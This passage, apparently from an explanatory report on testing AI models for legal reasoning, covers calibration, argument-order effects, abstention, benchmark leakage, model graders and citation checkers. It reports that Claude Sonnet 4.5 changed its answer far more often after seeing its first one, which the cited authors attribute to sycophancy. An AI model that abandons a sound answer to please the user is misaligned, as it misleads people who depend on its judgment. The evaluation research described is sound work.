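The court's decision is a weak standard of correctness here because the judges disagreed and o1 had instructions to present both sides equally well. The models are also old. But the nurse's question about a single witness might be just as close, and he couldn't tell that from the tone of one answer.

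Newer models appear much more confident on famous cases. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models the facts and central question of 110 US Supreme Court cases that had a dissent. On average, the models' answers matched the Court's rather than the dissent's 91% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues think the models had mostly memorized the decisions. If so, a calibration test on well-known rulings would make the models look much better calibrated than they are on undecided cases such as the nurse's appeal, because a model can be confident and right about a case it has memorized.

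### Persuasion by advocates

A good judge listens to arguments without automatically siding with the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how well models do this, using 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote short arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, acted as judges and chose a winner. Three of the four advocate models also served as judges.

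Each advocate argued for either side at random. If the quality of advocacy made no difference, each would therefore win about half the time. For two advocates, the measure of persuadability is

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their wins and *n* is the number of contests. If one advocate wins 75 of 100, *p* is 0.25.

Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. For the most unequal pair, the range was 63% to over 90%. The nurse's chances before a judge at the high end of that range could depend heavily on whether he can afford a good lawyer.

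Better arguments should win more often, so some of this is desirable. The content of the arguments did affect who won. In all eight match-ups between a model that had seen the real case's arguments and a copy of itself that had not, the better-informed copy won more often, though usually by a small margin.

But the judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The models may therefore also have responded to something that people don't value. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, so their rankings are a rough standard. No human judges took the test, so the results can't show whether models are easier to persuade than judges are.

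The effect of argument order is harder to defend. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments and counted how often the winner changed. In another test, each model decided a case without any arguments, then read one argument for the opposite result, either in a new conversation or directly after its first answer.

| Judge model | Winner changed with the order | Changed its answer, new conversation | Changed its answer, after seeing its first one |
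|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The figures for the first three models come from the higher of two reasoning settings. Random variation explains only part of the effect of order. For example, Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time when given no arguments.

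The table suggests that GPT-5 nano couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. It also had one of the lowest persuadability scores when it was given both sides' arguments, so a developer who looked only at that score might mistake the model for an independent judge and choose the worst one in the table.

The last two columns are also relevant to whether models treat their own confident answers as reliable. GPT-5.1 was less likely to change its first answer when it could see it, but Claude was five times as likely to do so. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which they trace to later training for helpfulness. Rulings are an unlikely source of this tendency, since judges don't normally reverse a decision because the losing side objects.

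### Models and human judges

In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, GPT-4o was indifferent to whether the defendant was sympathetic, like law students who had done the same exercise. By contrast, sympathy influenced the federal judges' decisions more than precedent did. GPT-4o was therefore formalist, in that it applied the rules strictly and ignored other considerations.

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) tried to change this. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it outright to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

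Claude wrote that article, and the two researchers lightly edited it. It concludes that formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's "architecture", but the experiment did not test that. This is a small example of a model sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner suggested that models learn the "official story" of law from the formal reasoning in rulings, without access to what really influenced the judges' decisions. The models' resemblance to law students fits this explanation, since students also learn law largely from published opinions.

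But strict rule-following has advantages. In another experiment Posner described, judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. They reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models made none.

A larger study suggests that a model's instructions can also cause the formalism. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Humans balanced law against justice. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice ignored the law.

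A model that had only absorbed the official story should lean towards the rules under either instruction. This one-sidedness looks more like the result of following instructions too literally, which suggests that it comes from later training. Katz and Zamir also found that the models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do. GPT-4o's formalism is therefore probably less fixed than Posner and Saran's experiment suggested.

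Katz and Zamir's models varied much less than the humans did, and in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* the models' sentences were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is compatible with the instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found, because a model can vary less than a group of people and still change its answer when a question is close.

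### Written reasons and what caused the answer

A model that predicts the nurse's appeal will fail may give three paragraphs of reasons that read like a judge's. The experiments on unstable answers give good grounds to doubt that these paragraphs describe how the model reached its answer.

A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found none of the analysis unsound. In a free speech case, the law required a restriction to be no broader than necessary. The models upheld the restriction in some answers, concluding that it met this standard, and struck it down in others, concluding that it didn't.

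The facts, the law and the prompt were identical each time, so they can't explain why the answers differed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the cause may be tiny differences in how computers round numbers or in the order in which they add them. Someone reading either answer would see only a sensible legal argument.

The written reasons may still affect the result. A model calculates each token from the text before it, including its own reasoning, so one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. In that case the reasoning helped produce the answer, but it doesn't show why the model produced that argument instead of the other.

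Suttle and Lillis noticed that the models' choice of winner occasionally seemed to contradict their reasoning, as Qwen's did when it acquitted defendants in the Korean cases. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, having to give reasons affected human decisions but had little effect on the models'.

Training on explanations that a teacher model wrote after seeing the court's decision can widen the gap.

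Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by changing something that would never appear in them, such as the order of the arguments. If the model rejects a nurse's appeal when the prosecution's argument comes first but allows it when that argument comes second, the order affected its decision, however good the legal explanation sounds.

If the legal realists are right, a judge's published reasons, like a model's, may not be what led to the decision. A higher court can still review whether those reasons justify the result. A lawyer can likewise check whether a model's reasons support its conclusion, without assuming they describe how the model reached it.

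### Abstaining, showing both sides and learning from dissents

The simplest remedy is to let a model abstain, meaning that it declines to answer when it isn't sure enough. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A simple reward for matching the court doesn't penalize wrong answers, so it teaches the model to always answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

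This works only if the model is calibrated. The model that states 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time would answer every question and lose an average of 0.2 points per question, so it would score higher by answering none. A developer who knows this can treat its 90% as 70%, but the correction may fail on questions unlike the ones used to measure the gap.

A model could also abstain when its repeated answers to the same question conflict. This would have removed some of the unstable answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, but at least 41% of Claude's remaining answers would still have differed from the court's.

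Offering the model a way to express doubt also helps. Zheng and colleagues had ten models classify the legal philosophy of Supreme Court opinions, for example whether an opinion followed a law's text or its purpose, and included "hard to say" as an option. Every model chose it more often on questions where three human annotators disagreed. For seven of the ten, the most common mismatch with an annotator was that the model chose "hard to say" and the annotator didn't.

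Current models can evidently recognise some unclear questions. The tests of instability and persuadability hide this ability because the models had to name a winner. But in an earlier study by Scher (2026), GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with a federal appeals court in four of eight cases about whether a legal text was ambiguous. With so few cases, its true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

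A model that abstains too often would be useless to the people who most need help. If the nurse has no lawyer, he learns nothing from "I can't say." A better answer might be that the appeal will probably fail because courts can convict on one witness's word, but that his chances improve if the colleague couldn't see the cabinet clearly. This gives him the other side's best argument and a fact to check. Simon and Scurich's experiment suggests that lay readers would welcome such an answer.

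However, a model can learn to sound balanced as a style, just as it can learn to sound certain. If it presents every case as finely balanced, the nurse can't tell whether his own case is. Developers should check that the model hedges more on questions it often gets wrong.

Dissents could supply better training data. If two judges vote to uphold a conviction and one votes to overturn it, a developer could train on all three votes instead of only the outcome. Next-token training would then push the model's probability for "uphold" towards two thirds rather than 100%.

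Including dissents in the training data is probably not enough. The models whose answers agreed with the Supreme Court 91% of the time had very likely been trained on many of the dissents. Showing a model the majority opinion and the dissent together may work better. When Zheng and colleagues did this, every model agreed more closely with the human annotators about the opinions' legal philosophy, though the experiment didn't measure confidence.

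The votes are an imperfect measure of doubt, because three judges who hear a case together influence one another. Judges may also vote unanimously in a case they found difficult. When a trial judge sits alone, nobody can dissent, so this method can't recover any doubts the judge had about the nurse's conviction.

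## Testing legal reasoning models

Before using a legal reasoning model in the nurse's appeal, his lawyer would want to know how good it is. Developers publish many test scores, but the tests measure different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Exam questions test knowledge of legal rules, and comparisons with real outcomes test prediction. Experts can grade a model's written reasons. Other tests measure whether a model can find mistakes in a judgment, or whether people work better with its help.

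### Exam-style questions

LegalBench is a large crowd-sourced collection of short legal tasks, such as spotting an issue, recalling a rule or interpreting a clause. *LegalBench* (2026), a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56% on October 13, 2026. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon were within 0.3 points of it. GPT-5, which is over a year old, scored 86.02%, so the test now barely separates the leading models. GLM Legal, a specialised model, scored 86.23%, slightly more than the 84.84% of GLM 5.3, a general model from the same family.

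Questions with a single official answer are easy to mark, but that answer can be debatable. In one LegalBench question, the model must identify where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. Vals AI marked one answer wrong because it gave Rule 5 as the main source, although it also mentioned Rule 4.

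Models can also sometimes answer multiple-choice legal exams from the options alone, according to earlier work mentioned in *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026). Removing the questions that one model could guess didn't stop another model from guessing some of the rest. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) cites an Indian study in which leading models beat the best human candidates on multiple-choice papers but consistently failed at long written answers, which are much more like the nurse's appeal.

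### Agreement with the court

Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law from 22 European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. They asked it to predict whether the court found a violation, and to give reasons. It was right 77% to 82% of the time, depending on its instructions. The court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so GPT-5.4's best result was one case better than always answering "violation".

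Three senior law students also graded how complete the model's reasons were compared with the court's. On a scale up to 5, the reasons averaged 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. The correlation between good reasons and correct predictions was 0.08, close to zero, though the sample is small enough that the true correlation could be about 0.3. Even so, nobody could have used the accuracy figures to find the best reasoning. Expert-written instructions raised the average grade from 3.95 to 4.45, while accuracy fell from 82% to 77%.

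A model can earn full marks for a prediction even when its reason is wrong. Suppose the appeal court overturns the nurse's conviction because the police searched his locker unlawfully. A model correctly predicts that he will win, but its reason is that a court can't convict anyone on one witness's word. That misstates the law, and a lawyer who relied on it would write the wrong appeal.

Putta, Devasier and Li (2026), in *CaseFacts*, use a stricter score. Their models read everyday claims about US Supreme Court law, decide whether each is supported, refuted or overruled, and name the cases that settle it. The main score for a claim is

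$$\text{score} = E \times V$$

where *V* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and *E* is the share of the correct cases that the model found. If it found fewer than half, *E* drops to 0, so a lucky verdict with the wrong precedent earns nothing. GPT-4o did worse on this test with unrestricted web search than from memory, because it often retrieved irrelevant cases.

The court's decision can also be wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court had granted a default judgment, meaning the claimant won because the defendant didn't respond. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the claimant should have corrected first.

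The court's decision was "grant" in all 188 cases, so if models were scored on agreement with the court, a program that always answered "grant" would get a perfect score and a model that spotted the defects would score lower. Worledge and colleagues therefore had three trained law students check each case against the legal requirements, and treated the majority answer as the correct one.

### Answers hidden in the test

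The text of a test question can also reveal the answer, just as the wording of a ruling can reveal the outcome. Ovcharov studied benchmarks that take their correct answers from court databases. In one Dutch task, a model has to classify a document as a judgment or an advisory opinion. A simple program that searched the document's opening for the name of either category scored 96%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

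Ovcharov then replaced the category names with a mask and ran the models again. One model's accuracy on the Dutch task fell from 100% to 52%, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 0.1 points, so the leak had made weak models look as good as strong ones. Most of these tasks concern the type of document or court rather than the outcome of a case. On the French task of predicting outcomes from the facts, the keyword search was no better than always giving the most common answer, which scored 32%. Seven of the nine models scored between 30% and 41%.

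### Famous rulings and date splits

A model may also have memorised a case's outcome during training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites evidence that larger models memorise more. The risk is greater for famous cases, because other rulings, textbooks and news reports also give their outcomes. In early experiments, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised popular human rights cases.

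*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a clear example of leakage in a model's forecast of *Hargress*, a US federal appeal. The model was supposed to use only information available about two weeks before the decision. It gave one outcome a probability of 0, which was exactly right, but all five claims in its explanation described the decision itself. After a checking program made it replace those claims with earlier information, the probability rose to 0.15. This was an extreme case, and legal forecasts had less leakage on average than the other kinds of forecast in the study.

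The usual precaution is a date split, or testing a model only on rulings newer than its training data. *VERDICT* (2026), for example, presents a test set of Chinese criminal cases decided after January 1, 2025. The test set keeps only the charges and law articles that also appear in the older CAIL2018 dataset, so it can't measure how well a model handles a new offence.

Date splits, which test a model on rulings newer than its training data, don't always work. According to research cited in *Reading or Remembering?*, the date when a model's knowledge ends often differs from the date its developer gives. Recent models also leave few newer rulings to test on. Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on cases published from April 2025 onward, but its knowledge runs to August 31, 2025, so it might have seen about half of them. Testing an older model would have reduced this risk but revealed less about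 current models.

Even a new ruling may repeat information the model has already read. If a court decides the nurse's appeal in 2026, the model may have read the trial ruling in 2024. A search tool can cause the same problem by finding documents from after the decision, as happened in *Hargress* when the model could retrieve sources.

Researchers often look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff. A drop in scores on the later cases is hard to interpret, because the law and the cases also change over time. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports experiments with 428,000 Ukrainian decisions from three periods. Models trained on one period did worse on others, and earlier training on Swiss cases didn't prevent this.

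The absence of a drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff isn't conclusive either. *Test of Time* (2025) found no such drop for eight models on maths and physics questions spanning 26 months, even though the older questions predated the models' cutoffs.

A better check is to compare models with different cutoffs on the same texts, as *Reading or Remembering?* does in economic forecasting. These invented scores show how it could work with rulings:

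| Model | Rulings from 2024 | Rulings from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| knowledge ends in 2023 | 68% | 64% |
| knowledge ends in 2025 | 80% | 66% |

The older model had seen neither set of cases, so its 4-point drop suggests that the 2026 cases are harder. The newer model's score drops by 14 points. The extra 10 points probably come from its memory of cases in the other set, provided that its general improvement helps equally with both sets.

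### Graders and model graders

Expert graders can catch faulty reasoning that an accuracy score misses. In one of Raina and colleagues' cases, about a restriction on printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported finding the restriction unlawful, but the court had accepted that it was lawful. The model had relied on a lower Turkish court's decision that Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned. It also missed that guards can't check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. However, the model was at a disadvantage because nobody had told it that the two sides agreed on lawfulness.

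Grading like this is slow, so many developers use another model as the grader. Raina and colleagues compared the marks given by three models with the average marks of the three students, who worked under an expert's supervision but were not yet lawyers. For completeness of reasoning, the correlations were 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7. The models' marks were much closer to one another than the students' marks were. Raina and colleagues conclude that model graders are consistent but can't replace people.

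The conclusion is sensible, but the low correlations are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The students' marks were within one point of each other 87% of the time, mainly because nearly all the marks were high. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the students scored only 0.09. If that figure is taken as the reliability of one student's marks, the reliability of an average of three is

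$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

Even a perfect grader's marks would then correlate with the students' average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks much better against that limit. The models may share a bias, or they may have detected differences in quality that the students' marks were too coarse to record.

The students and the model graders also disagreed about where GPT-5.4 was weakest. The students gave their lowest marks for whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society, which takes the most judgement. With two of the three sets of instructions, the model graders gave their lowest marks for whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. A developer who relied on the model graders might try to fix the wrong step. More detailed guidance may help. In a study of Greek bar exam answers that Raina and colleagues cite, model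 graders agreed with experts only when they had guidelines linked to specific passages in the experts' reference answers.

### Finding errors in judgments

*AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models review judgments rather than predict them. It contains 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, some with inserted errors such as a wrong charge, a fine outside the legal range or a prison term above the maximum. If the maximum for the nurse's theft were 12 months, a model should flag a 14-month term as too long. Fourteen models had to detect errors, name their type and correct them.

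About 80% of the judgments had no inserted error, so a program that never reported an error would be about 80% accurate. The 80% figure and the table's two middle columns come from a rough calculation based on the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy at detection | Errors caught | Sound judgments flagged | Accuracy at correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 92.3% | 71% | 2% | 72.6% |
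| Qwen3-Max | 92.0% | 86% | 6% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4% | 84% | 13% | 50.9% |
| Farui-Plus, legal | 48.1% | 90% | 62% | 52.7% |
| LawLLM-7B, legal | 26.3% | 99% | 92% | 31.3% |

Kimi and Qwen have almost the same accuracy, but Qwen catches more errors and raises more false alarms. The two legal models wrongly flag most sound judgments, which makes them useless as reviewers. Both are weaker than current legal models such as LegalOne, which was not in the comparison.

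Li and colleagues also report that people did substantially better than Qwen3-Max on 150 of the cases. This is true for correction, where people scored 70.1 and the model 53.8, but the detection scores were close, at 49.5 and 48.5. Both detection scores are probably low because the sample contained only flawed judgments. The measure averages the scores for flawed and sound judgments, so it can't exceed 50 when one kind is missing. If that explanation is right, people caught about 98% of the errors and the model about 94%, but the comparison doesn't measure how often either would flag a sound judgment as flawed.

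The test doesn't reward a model for copying a court's mistake, at least where the researchers inserted the mistake. But it still treats every unaltered judgment as correct, and the Los Angeles audit gives good reason to doubt that. The original judgments are also public, so a model might recognise an altered sentence because it has memorised the original.

### Whole tasks and trials with people

Legal work usually involves many steps. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, gives a model a folder of documents and asks it to produce work such as a contract with tracked changes. The model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. On November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led, passing 27.08% of tasks, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.25% and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5.00%, although earlier Fable models lead LegalBench.

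Gemini met 96.3% of the individual criteria. The two figures are compatible, because small failures add up. If a task had 35 independent criteria, a model that met each with a probability of 0.963 would pass the task only 27% of the time:

$$0.963^{35} \approx 0.27$$

Grading mistakes also add up. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. If a grader wrongly marked 1% of met criteria as unmet, perfect answers would fail about 30% of such tasks. Harvey has already removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet.

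An earlier run by Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, showed a similar pattern. In July, Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 93.6% of criteria but passing 14.2% of tasks. The two runs used different versions of the test, so comparing them doesn't show how much models improved in between. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) concludes from several such benchmarks that success at single legal tasks doesn't yet mean that a model can do long ones reliably.

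These tests leave out the lawyer who would check the result. Worledge and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 66 law students reviewed default judgments, with or without an AI assistant that quoted relevant passages from the case files. Averaged across the requirements they checked, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. For requirements that took extensive searching, errors fell by up to 62%. The assistant's own accuracy didn't differ meaningfully when the researchers changed defendants' names to suggest another race or gender.

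The court's own staff spend about four minutes on a case, less time than the students had. They might therefore benefit more than the students, but they might also check the quotations less carefully. *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, from the University of Minnesota Law School, describes another trial with law students. Students often improved weak drafts with AI, but some strong drafts got worse.

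There is less evidence from practising lawyers. One trial that Worledge and colleagues cite tested four lawyers and measured the time they saved, but not the change in accuracy. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and AI tools took a few seconds on the same tasks. This doesn't show whether a lawyer works better with a tool than without one. None of these trials isolates the effect of training a model on rulings.

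### Automated citation checking

Liu and colleagues, who measured how often ChatGPT invents cases, also built LePhantomCite, a dataset for testing programs that check citations. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from American appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 were written by language models and state what a case decided. About a quarter of the 4,499 citations in the dataset contain an error.

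GPT-5 with search tools had a recall of 84.4%, meaning that it found 84.4% of the errors, but an F1 of only 55.0%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Solving for precision gives

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.550 \times 0.844}{2 \times 0.844 - 0.550} \approx 0.408$$

so only about 41% of its warnings were right. The paper also gives 40.8%. The table shows what this would mean for a set of documents with 100 errors.

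| Checker | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| GPT-5 with search | 84 | 16 | 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | 20 |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also had search tools. Its F1 was 68.8%, the highest in the study, but it missed more than twice as many errors as GPT-5 with search. A court clerk with little time might prefer Claude Code because it raised fewer false alarms, while the nurse's lawyer, who could face a sanction for one false case, might accept more false alarms from GPT-5 to catch more errors.

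The false alarms would be a bigger problem with ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the benchmark. Liu and colleagues found that 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations were false. If the same share of citations in ordinary briefs were wrong, and GPT-5 raised false alarms at the same rate as on the benchmark, only about 13% of its warnings would be right. But some apparent false alarms are useful, because the agents found more than ten typing errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

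GPT-5 found 95.2% of the misquotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Page numbers are often available only in commercial databases. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

Gaps in a database also cause false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup didn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, partly because it looked elsewhere before deciding.

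The same problem explains why the apparent rate of false citations in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* fell so sharply when the database grew. All 54 citations flagged with the smaller database were to real provisions of Ukrainian law. With the fuller database, the checker flagged four citations, of which two were false, one was real, and one may have been to a repealed provision.

With a fuller database, the warnings were more trustworthy but too few to rank the models. None of the four models was reliably better than another with either version of the database. Checking whether citations exist is still useful for catching invented ones, but a test that compares good models has to measure whether the cited source supports the claim.

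*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a benchmark of 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The model gets each claim with the full decision and must say whether the decision supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best, with 97% accuracy.

Across seven models, 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted were wrongly marked as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims it didn't address. Llama 3.3 wrongly marked 48.8% of the unaddressed claims as supported. Models therefore detect contradictions more reliably than missing support. If the nurse's lawyer cited a real ruling that never mentions single witnesses, a checker would be most likely to miss that kind of error.

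The 97% may be inflated, because Gemini 3 Flash Preview also helped build the test by extracting the real examples on which the claims were modelled. Some of the supposed errors are also debatable. One decision cites a traffic law by number, and a claim describes the offence as leaving the scene of an accident. The benchmark counts that claim as unsupported because those words don't appear in the decision, but many lawyers would accept it.

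### What a test report should contain

A developer who trains a model on rulings should publish enough information for a court or lawyer to judge whether the model's test scores apply to their cases.

| Part of the report | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Data dates | the dates of the training rulings, the base model's cutoff and the dates of the test cases |
| Leakage checks | the scores of a keyword search and of always giving the commonest answer, and the model's score with revealing words masked |
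| Correct answers | who decided them, and how often those people agreed |
| Counterfactual tests | how answers change when a decisive fact changes, and when only a name, sex or home town does |
| Identity attack | how many people in masked rulings a search agent names correctly, and how many it names wrongly |
| Citation support | the shares of citations that exist, support the claim and are still good law |
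| Calibration | how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence, on rulings newer than its training data |

Every score also needs a margin of error. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For a model with 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points on a test of 22 cases and 2.5 points on a test of 1,000. With only 22 cases, a model that scores 82% could easily be worse than one that scores 77%.

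The developer should test the complete system, including its search tool, and keep a copy of the database. Routine maintenance overwrote the smaller Ukrainian database within ten weeks, so nobody can repeat that half of the experiment exactly.

The report should also give the base model's results on the same tests, so readers can see which problems existed before the legal training.
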